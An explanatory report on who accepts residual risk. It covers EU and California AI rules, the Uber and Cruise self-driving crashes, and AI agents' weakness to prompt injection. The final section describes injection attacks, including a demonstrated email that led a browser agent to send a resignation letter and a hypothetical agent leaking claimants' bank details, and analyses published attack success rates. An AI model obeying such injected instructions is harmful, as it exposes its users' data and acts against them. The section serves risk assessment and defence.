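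The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Providers therefore have no finished EU standard on risk management to consult about what "acceptable" means. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only postponed the rules and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. She is right that a later date doesn't make the test clearer, though the standards might if they are ready by then.

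### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply. Providers of the most powerful models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must set acceptance criteria for each serious risk, check the model against them and decide whether to proceed. They must also assign responsibility for managing the risks.

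Suppose a developer decides that its model is acceptable only if it can complete at most 40% of the steps in a simulated cyberattack. The Code requires a safety margin, so the developer might set its working limit at 30%. A model that completed 33% of the steps would then fail.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the margin must allow for the possibility that testers did not draw out the model's full ability, that the model may improve after the test (for instance, when someone connects it to better tools), and that attackers may get around its safeguards. How wide the margin should be is a matter of judgment, but a developer that uses none is in effect assuming that none of these problems exist. The paper finds that companies often leave the margin out.

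If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model, withhold it, or withdraw it if it is already on the market. If the developer goes ahead, it must give its reasons in a report on the model. The Code allows the developer to express the risk as a number, a matrix or a single label such as "moderate". A single label is open to the same misreadings as "low".

Following the Code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance with the Act that following a harmonised standard would, although the Commission presents the two as comparable.

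### Why capability stands in for risk

Other industries state their acceptance criteria in terms of harm. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The regulator sets that figure, not the airlines. AI companies usually set capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

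A developer can test capability before release. To estimate the probability of an attack, it would also need to know how many people want to carry one out, what else they need and how often safeguards would stop them. There is little experience on which to base such an estimate, so a capability threshold is a sensible trigger for caution.

But it is a poor measure of residual risk. A model has the same capabilities whether a company offers it only to vetted hospitals or lets anyone download it, but the second is much riskier. *Open Problems* also notes that capability tests are badly suited to measuring harms such as violations of fundamental rights. A test of how well a model reads CVs, for example, would not show how an employer treats rejected applicants.

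Some companies also judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. The answer depends on the comparison. If each new model adds 5% to the risk of the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

A company that compares itself with its competitors can make the problem worse, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Marginal risk is still useful for deciding whether withholding one model would prevent any harm, but it can't show whether total risk has become too high.

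Article 9 requires a judgment of overall residual risk for a hiring tool, but companies seldom make one for their most powerful models, partly because the risks have no common unit. A simple method weights each risk and adds up the results, but someone must then decide how many stolen bank accounts are as bad as one death. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and one harm may make another more likely. *Open Problems* finds little research on whether older methods of combining risks work for AI.

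Some industries let a company offset a new risk by reducing another one at least as much. With AI, the new risk may fall on different people from those who benefit from the reduction. Better protection against biological weapons does not compensate a job applicant who faces more discrimination. A developer could at least refuse to release a model if any single risk is unacceptable. This does not require measuring different risks in a common unit, but it also does not determine whether the total risk is acceptable.

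### California's disclosure law

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a report on each model they release and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include help with biological weapons, crimes that a model commits autonomously (such as cyberattacks), and loss of control over a model. An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach" and noted that the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The law does not require anyone to judge a risk acceptable, and it would not cover the harm done by the hiring tool.

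*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as one. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a company promises to stop development when a model passes a certain score, anyone with the score can check whether it did, but a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to break. A $1 million fine is also only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer with these duties.

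*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law's general approach. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. Under SB 53, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report describes this as a first step that could produce evidence for better laws. It also treats the level of detail in the frameworks as an open question for California. This matters because officials can only verify claims that are specific enough to test.

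*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that transparency alone is insufficient. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* takes the opposite view. Even OpenAI, which the law regulates, called in August 2026 for California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

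Disclosure is most useful to people who can act on it. A large customer can read a model report and choose another supplier, and a legislator can propose a stricter law. Someone whose hospital has its computers disabled by an AI-assisted attack can do neither in time. If a developer stated in its published framework that it accepted a high risk of such attacks, it might lose customers, but SB 53 would not forbid it from releasing the model.

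### Auditors and final decisions

The US federal government has no equivalent law, but it has obtained voluntary promises. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against. Even with those standards, an auditor can establish whether a company followed its own process, but someone at the company must still decide how much risk to accept.

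The companies' own frameworks often leave unclear who must accept the residual risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by the research group SaferAI in December 2025, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall is not due to the difficulty of the science.

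SaferAI scored twelve companies' written frameworks, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores don't measure what companies did, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. Some SaferAI staff had helped devise the benchmark, and companies may have revised their frameworks since. The written commitments still matter for residual risk, because outsiders can hold a company only to a limit it has stated.

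The study found that most companies kept wide discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a related role and scored 25% on this point, while the other eight, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, described none. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

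Microsoft at least assigns the decision to its executive officers for AI governance or their delegates. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses safety cases for some risks, and Meta's sets thresholds that can lead the company to withhold a model or stop development. Both methods can improve a decision, but someone must still accept the safety case or decide that the model has crossed the threshold. A company could make that person easy to identify by including in its framework the job titles of whoever decides and whoever can overrule them.

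## Self-driving cars: the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

When a company runs self-driving cars on public roads, pedestrians and other drivers bear much of the residual risk. They can't refuse it, so they depend on the company to control the risk and on regulators to decide whether the cars may be there. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, after the company had removed several safeguards and left one employee to manage the remaining risk. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Cruise did not plainly tell its main regulators about the dragging.

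### What Uber's car detected

Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car was a Volvo SUV with the company's experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later worked out from the car's data what the system had detected. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

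| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
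| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, with no room left to steer around her, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Gave up control as the operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop but never correctly predicted her path. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who intend to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

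### Three safeguards and one operator

Uber had programmed the one-second delay before emergency braking because the system sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist, and braking hard for each of them would also have been dangerous. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm alerted her when the delay began, so she had to notice the emergency herself. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits when the delay ended, it would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact.

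The delay was only part of the problem, because Uber also limited how quickly the system could increase its braking. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Full braking at that moment could in theory have stopped the car just short of her, but under Uber's limit it would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. But Uber's system did not fully replace the braking it switched off, so the operator lost an independent backup. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre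 recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy and also found that the standard car would avoid it or slow down considerably.

The third safeguard was a second person in the car. Until autumn 2017, Uber used two people per car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator, with a tablet that made note-taking simpler. Uber called this an operational decision that let it run more cars. It may have treated the move as a staffing change because the second person's official job was taking notes. But a colleague in the next seat can also spot a pedestrian, and is likely to object if the driver picks up a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people per car.

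The NTSB gives Uber's reason for each of these choices but does not name anyone who accepted the resulting risk. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 staff but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had the safety manager's duties, but no experience in safety management. The benefits agency's head of claims has the same conflict of interest, but nobody at Uber seems to have asked even the head of operations to sign for the risk.

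Uber's crash record helped in judging the risk of minor collisions, but it gave almost no evidence of what would happen when a pedestrian crossed in the dark. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Someone looking only at this record might have seen little reason to worry.

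Uber could have reduced the risk before the crash with the changes it made afterwards. By December 2018 it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the delay before braking and gone back to two people per car. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. In a simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash.

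### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Its investigations do not determine legal liability.

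Prosecutors treated Uber and the car's operator differently after the 2018 crash. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

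In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares an automated system's nearest human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal blame and the system's reputation survives, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where the public blamed operators who had been working with misleading instruments.

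The Tempe case fits this description only in part. Vasquez had working brakes and a clear view, and she was forbidden to use her phone. Her instruments did not mislead her. She would probably have prevented the death if she had done her job, so it would be wrong to describe her as a bystander whom Uber chose to blame.

But people are bad at the job Vasquez was doing. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people monitor automation less carefully when it seldom fails, and Vasquez had driven this route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Other operators' violations do not excuse Vasquez because, as Thompson argues, such an excuse would clear everyone who ever held the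 job. They do count against Uber, which knew that operators were using their phones and still removed the second person from the car.

Elish's idea therefore fits the law's division of blame better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. She deserved some of the blame, but no executive had to explain to a court why the safety of everyone on the road depended on one person's attention. Several teams had made Uber's choices over many months, an example of the problem of many hands, whereas a camera had recorded exactly where Vasquez was looking.

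### What a permit accepts

A regulator that lets a company put experimental cars on the road accepts some risk on the public's behalf. Arizona did so with little scrutiny of the companies. Under a 2015 executive order, they could test self-driving cars without applying to the state, as long as someone could direct the car if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before Herzberg's death, required a written statement from companies whose cars had nobody inside, but the state had no process for checking it. Uber was exempt because its cars had operators. The presence of Vasquez, the last safeguard, therefore meant that the state required no evidence about the other safeguards.

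The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit. California already required permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues them to companies for testing and deploying driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the companies' passenger services. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if safety requires it.

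This power, like the conditions that the benefits agency's director might set, is useful only if somebody reports the problem. The DMV depended on Cruise to tell it promptly about anything that undermined its reasons for granting the permit. On the morning after the San Francisco crash, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss a larger fleet.

### What Cruise knew by the morning

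At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light, and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, according to Cruise, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, but did not interview any regulators. In an early comment, Smith (2024) noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's, although GM was also a client.

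Early news stories blamed Cruise's car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders spent the night trying to correct them. Cruise had a short video that proved the stories wrong, and staff showed journalists a version that ended before the car dragged the woman. They also told journalists that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting her, which they believed at the time.

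At 3:45 a.m. Matthew Wood, the company's director of systems integrity, posted in an online channel with 77 colleagues that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. By then Cruise also had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. The leaders decided not to correct the press statement, and staff kept giving journalists the false claim about the complete stop well into the afternoon.

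### A video in place of a sentence

For the regulators, Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and answer any questions. Several of them used the phrase "the video speaks for itself". This is what happened on 3 October:

| Who | What Cruise showed | Whether they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | Nobody mentioned it |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Part of the video, which kept freezing; the full file followed that afternoon | Nobody mentioned it at the meeting |
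| DMV | Probably the full video, with connection problems | Nobody mentioned it |
| CPUC, by telephone | Nothing; a Cruise employee recalls offering the video, but the CPUC's analyst denies it | Nobody mentioned it |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times, with no problems | They saw the car move again, asked about it, and Cruise confirmed it |

Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it. Nobody did, because the officials could not see that part of the video properly, and staff later marked the question "not discussed" in their notes. On the same call, someone remarked that the last thing you would want is for the car to move with a pedestrian underneath. None of Cruise's staff pointed out that the car had done this, and they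 disagree about who made the remark first.

Even some of Cruise's own executives did not learn from the video that the car had dragged someone. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, was with the DMV's director while a colleague played it. He told the investigators that he had been watching the officials' reactions rather than the screen and left the meeting still unaware of the dragging. A vice president who watched the video with the mayor's adviser noticed that the car moved again but not that it was dragging someone.

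Cruise would have avoided all this by saying, "After hitting her, our car stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath." A listener would not have missed that because of a poor connection or because he looked away at the wrong moment. Cruise would also have committed itself to a claim that officials could check against the video. Video is excellent evidence, but viewers must work out what matters in it, and the engineers who understood this video best had already done so.

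Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the lawyers and communications staff who reviewed his draft did not add it. Cruise included it only in the third report, on 3 November, after GM had urged it to and when the story had been public for four weeks. NHTSA already had video of the dragging, unlike the managers at Challenger's O-ring briefing, who received a chart that left out the crucial facts.

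Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. There is good reason to believe this, because Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and answered the city officials' questions, which would have been unlikely if it were trying to hide the dragging. But two senior employees were apparently relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and nobody corrected the DMV's impression that day. A company can fail to disclose something without deciding to hide it, if everyone is waiting for someone else to bring it up.

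### The decision to keep driving

Unlike Uber, Cruise made an explicit decision about its residual risk. Early in the afternoon of 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had improved the cars' ability to detect people underneath them or outside the area closest to them. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the evidence did not justify a grounding, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an engineering term for a very unusual situation. He also reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since the design allowed it to continue for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a safe place to pull over.

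Cruise's overall record was good, with more than five million miles driven and this crash the first in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. But one event is very little evidence about a rate. One such injury in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000.

An average also does not show how badly a car behaves in a rare situation. People seldom land in front of a moving car, but every Cruise car had the same software and might well have made the same mistake. A human driver who panics and drives on with someone underneath does not make other drivers more likely to do so. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The leaders had to judge both how often the situation would arise and what the cars would do in it, and the overall record helped only with the first.

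Vogt and West had the authority to accept the risk for Cruise, and they knew what they were accepting. The DMV, which was responsible for deciding whether the cars should stay on the road, did not have the same information. It learned of the dragging from another government agency, and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. It cited the danger from the cars themselves and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement, which had hindered the department in judging whether the cars were safe. The second reason is important because it treats missing information as a danger in itself. A regulator has to know about a fault before it can set restrictions that make the fault tolerable for a while.

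### The cost to Cruise

The penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. In January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and had offered $75,000, while the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. The CPUC settled for $112,500 that June. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November, it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. That admission weakens Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, though it does not establish what any particular employee intended.

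These fines total about $2.1 million. Losing the permit and the regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations in every city, cut its staff by 24% and lost most of its senior leaders, including Vogt. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash was also a factor, because it had taken Cruise off the road for a year while its main rival, Alphabet's Waymo, kept growing.

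### Robotaxi safety reporting in 2025 and 2026

Waymo publishes much more about its safety than Cruise did. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its researchers estimated that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company produced these figures itself, but it published its methods and data, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. The paper could not show much about deaths alone. The American rate is roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so even human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles.

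Crash rates also do not show dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 cases by late November, some of them after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, Waymo issued a recall in December, and the NTSB began its own inquiry in January 2026. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents would not have raised Waymo's injury rate. The regulators also had evidence from outside the company, which the DMV had lacked on the morning after the Cruise crash.

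Waymo handled its next serious incident more openly. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day and said publicly that the car had hit the child after braking from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. It also said that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison is self-serving, though it may be right, but Waymo did state explicitly that its car hit the child. NHTSA still opened an investigation, as it should when a car hits a child near a school.

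Tesla has been less open. It launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. In the crash reports it published that year, NHTSA withheld the descriptions of what happened as confidential business information at Tesla's request, so people who shared the road with the cars could not read them.

Reporting rules have since loosened federally and tightened in California. Since June 2025, NHTSA has given companies five days rather than one to report the most serious crashes. A company in Cruise's position would have more time to get its first report right, but regulators may also wait longer before they know enough to ground a fleet. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which they previously could not ticket because there was no driver. The notices give the DMV another source of information that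 does not depend on what a company chooses to report.

A permit could also treat average safety and severe failures separately, by setting a maximum crash rate and listing a few events that a company must report immediately and in plain words, such as a car moving with a person trapped underneath or passing a stopped school bus. Under such a permit, Cruise could have been within the crash limit on 3 October 2023 and still have had to call the DMV early that morning.

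## AI agents sold with a known weakness: prompt injection

Companies that sell AI agents have been much more open about their products' best-known weakness than Cruise was about its crash. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, such as answering email or filling in forms. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can try to give it instructions, and no developer knows how to prevent this completely. Customers use agents anyway, and it is often unclear who is accepting the remaining risk.

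Suppose the benefits agency gives its caseworkers an agent that reads claimants' emails, looks up their files and drafts replies. In an attack called prompt injection, a criminal sends an email with hidden instructions for the agent to forward other claimants' bank details to an outside address. If the agent does so, the criminal has stolen the data without breaking into any system.

### Why nobody has fixed it

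In SQL injection, an older weakness, an attacker types a command into a website's search box and the site's database runs it. Developers solved this by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the caseworker's request and the claimant's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the outside text, scan it for attacks, or train the model to favour the user's instructions. These measures make attacks harder but do not reliably separate instructions from data.

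In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told risk owners in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" and that no product can fully remove it. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he added, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also advised customers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" the attacks. This is good advice for risk owners because it treats refusing the risk as a normal outcome.

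The developers agree with him about the weakness. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A month earlier, Anthropic wrote that "no browser agent is immune". Both companies have since made attacks much harder, but neither claims to have solved the problem. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) calls prompt injection "a moving target", and in September both companies published tests in which some attacks still succeeded.

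### The resignation email

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Within days, according to Fortune (2025), users had posted examples of successful attacks on it. OpenAI had also trained an AI attacker to find weaknesses by trying each attack in a simulator, analyzing the agent's response and improving the attack. In one attack that OpenAI demonstrated, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

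OpenAI did not report any real victims. It retrained the agent and gave every Atlas user the new version in December. But people had been using Atlas for two months by then, and OpenAI had only just discovered this class of attack, so its customers could have accepted the general risk of prompt injection but not this particular form of it. ISO notes that residual risk can include unidentified risk, as it did here.

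OpenAI advised users to stay logged out of accounts the agent does not need, check its confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow tasks. This should help, though a request for an out-of-office reply is already a narrow task.

### One model, six figures

AI companies publish their test results in "system cards", long reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reported the following results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Gray Swan, a security firm, supplied the benchmark in the first two rows and the automated attacker in the last row.

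| Test | Safeguards against injection | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 1 attempt | Off | 0.2% |
| Benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts | Off | 2.0% |
| Web browsing, share of all attempts | Off | 3.7% |
| Web browsing, scenarios with at least one success in 10 attempts | Off | 11 of 129 (9%) |
| Web browsing, scenarios with at least one success in 10 attempts | On | 0 of 129 |
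| Coding, scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts | Off | 13 of 40 (33%) |

The agency's director could hear 0% from a salesman and 33% from a sceptic, and both figures would be true. She would need to ask which test most resembles her agency's work and whether her staff will have the safeguards on.

Journalists also had to choose which figure to lead with. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from the 0%, and explained further down that the result depended on "auto mode", which scans incoming text and blocks dangerous actions. A month earlier, VentureBeat had led with the finding that attacks on an older model, Opus 4.8, succeeded 31.5% of the time before safeguards. Anthropic put that model's rate at 0.08% with newer safeguards on. Both headlines had a basis in the data, but two executives who each saw a different one would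 have very different ideas of the risk.

By the rule of three, the 0% success rate in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Real attackers may invent methods the testers did not try.

OpenAI's documents differ in a similar way. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, describes the model as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than its predecessor but gives no rate. Further into the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks in an internal test, and that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time in Gray Swan's test. An executive who reads "99.79%" may conclude that the problem is nearly solved. The engineer who sets up the agent needs the 8.5% figure to see that she should plan for a successful attack.

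### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 will succeed is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Published results rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The July figures are from the Opus 5 card, and the September figures are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

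| Model | Date of results | 1 attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% in 15 | 1.5% |

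The main reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always succeeds on one of 100 tasks and never on the other 99, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks a task at random and tries it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Real tests fall between this extreme and one where all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In the browsing test of Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance, 98% of the scenarios would have been breached within ten attempts. Only 63% were, so the remaining scenarios must have been much harder to attack.

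This is only partly good news, because a criminal who learns which tasks are vulnerable will concentrate on those, and the average will then understate the danger. Attackers can also learn from each failure. Anthropic points out that its test attackers can practise on the exact scenarios and make many attempts without anyone noticing, which real attackers usually can't. That is a fair point about attacks on a company's private set-up, but a criminal can often buy the same product and practise on it at home.

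Attacks on different customers can also succeed or fail together. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, the attacker should expect ten successes. But if success depends mostly on the wording, 99 out of 100 differently worded emails might fool no agent, while the hundredth fools the agent in all thousand inboxes. Every copy of an agent may share the same weakness, as every Cruise car shared the same software fault.

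### Why the companies' rates are hard to compare

Anthropic reported a 20.0% attack success rate in 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI reported 27.0%. The figures differ because Gray Swan enlarged the benchmark from 1,130 attacks to about 1,800 between the two reports. The rate for Claude Opus 5 also more than doubled after the benchmark grew. Rivalry does not explain the difference, since OpenAI reported the higher rate for its own model.

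The test conditions vary as well. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but tested other companies' models in their public versions, which may include such protections. Models also tend to do worse against attacks that testers developed on them, so Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparison.

In a public contest that Anthropic reported in June, attack success rates ranged from 0.19% to 14.29% across models. Each contestant could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, but criminals who find an attack that works will reuse it. The rates are therefore useful for ranking the models but are a poor guide to how often a criminal would succeed.

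Some companies publish too little to allow comparison. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one kind of connection, and gave a "robustness" score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate. VentureBeat also reported that Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet in the model's card but gave no absolute rates for different uses. Failure rates vary with the type of use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks made directly through the chat and higher rates for those that come through tools or outside content, which is how an attack would reach the benefits agency.

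Even figures for one model from one company can change sharply. In the coding test, the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 13 to 27 out of 40. This may be because the September test included a separate safeguard, which sends some requests to the older Opus 4.8 when they look like dangerous cybersecurity or biology work. In July, 7% of attempts against Opus 4.8 had succeeded. If so, a safeguard against one risk increased another. However, Anthropic found no such effect on Gray Swan's main benchmark.

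In November 2025 Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks on its browser agent succeeded when the agent ran Claude Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards. The text rounded this to "1%". In August 2026 Anthropic tested the same model, with the best safeguards from November 2025, against stronger attacks by professional testers, and 16.7% succeeded. Some settings and the grading method had also changed, so the stronger attacks may not account for the whole increase. Still, a security chief who approved the agent in November because of the "1%" would have had good reason to reconsider, even if the product had not changed.

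### Who accepts what is left

The model company makes the first decision, which is whether to release the agent. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that its improvements had informed the decision to offer its browser agent to more customers. Anthropic thus explicitly accepted a stated residual risk, but the announcement doesn't name anyone who accepted it. Anthropic also said it publishes its results partly "to help customers make informed deployment decisions", which leaves customers to decide whether to deploy the agent.

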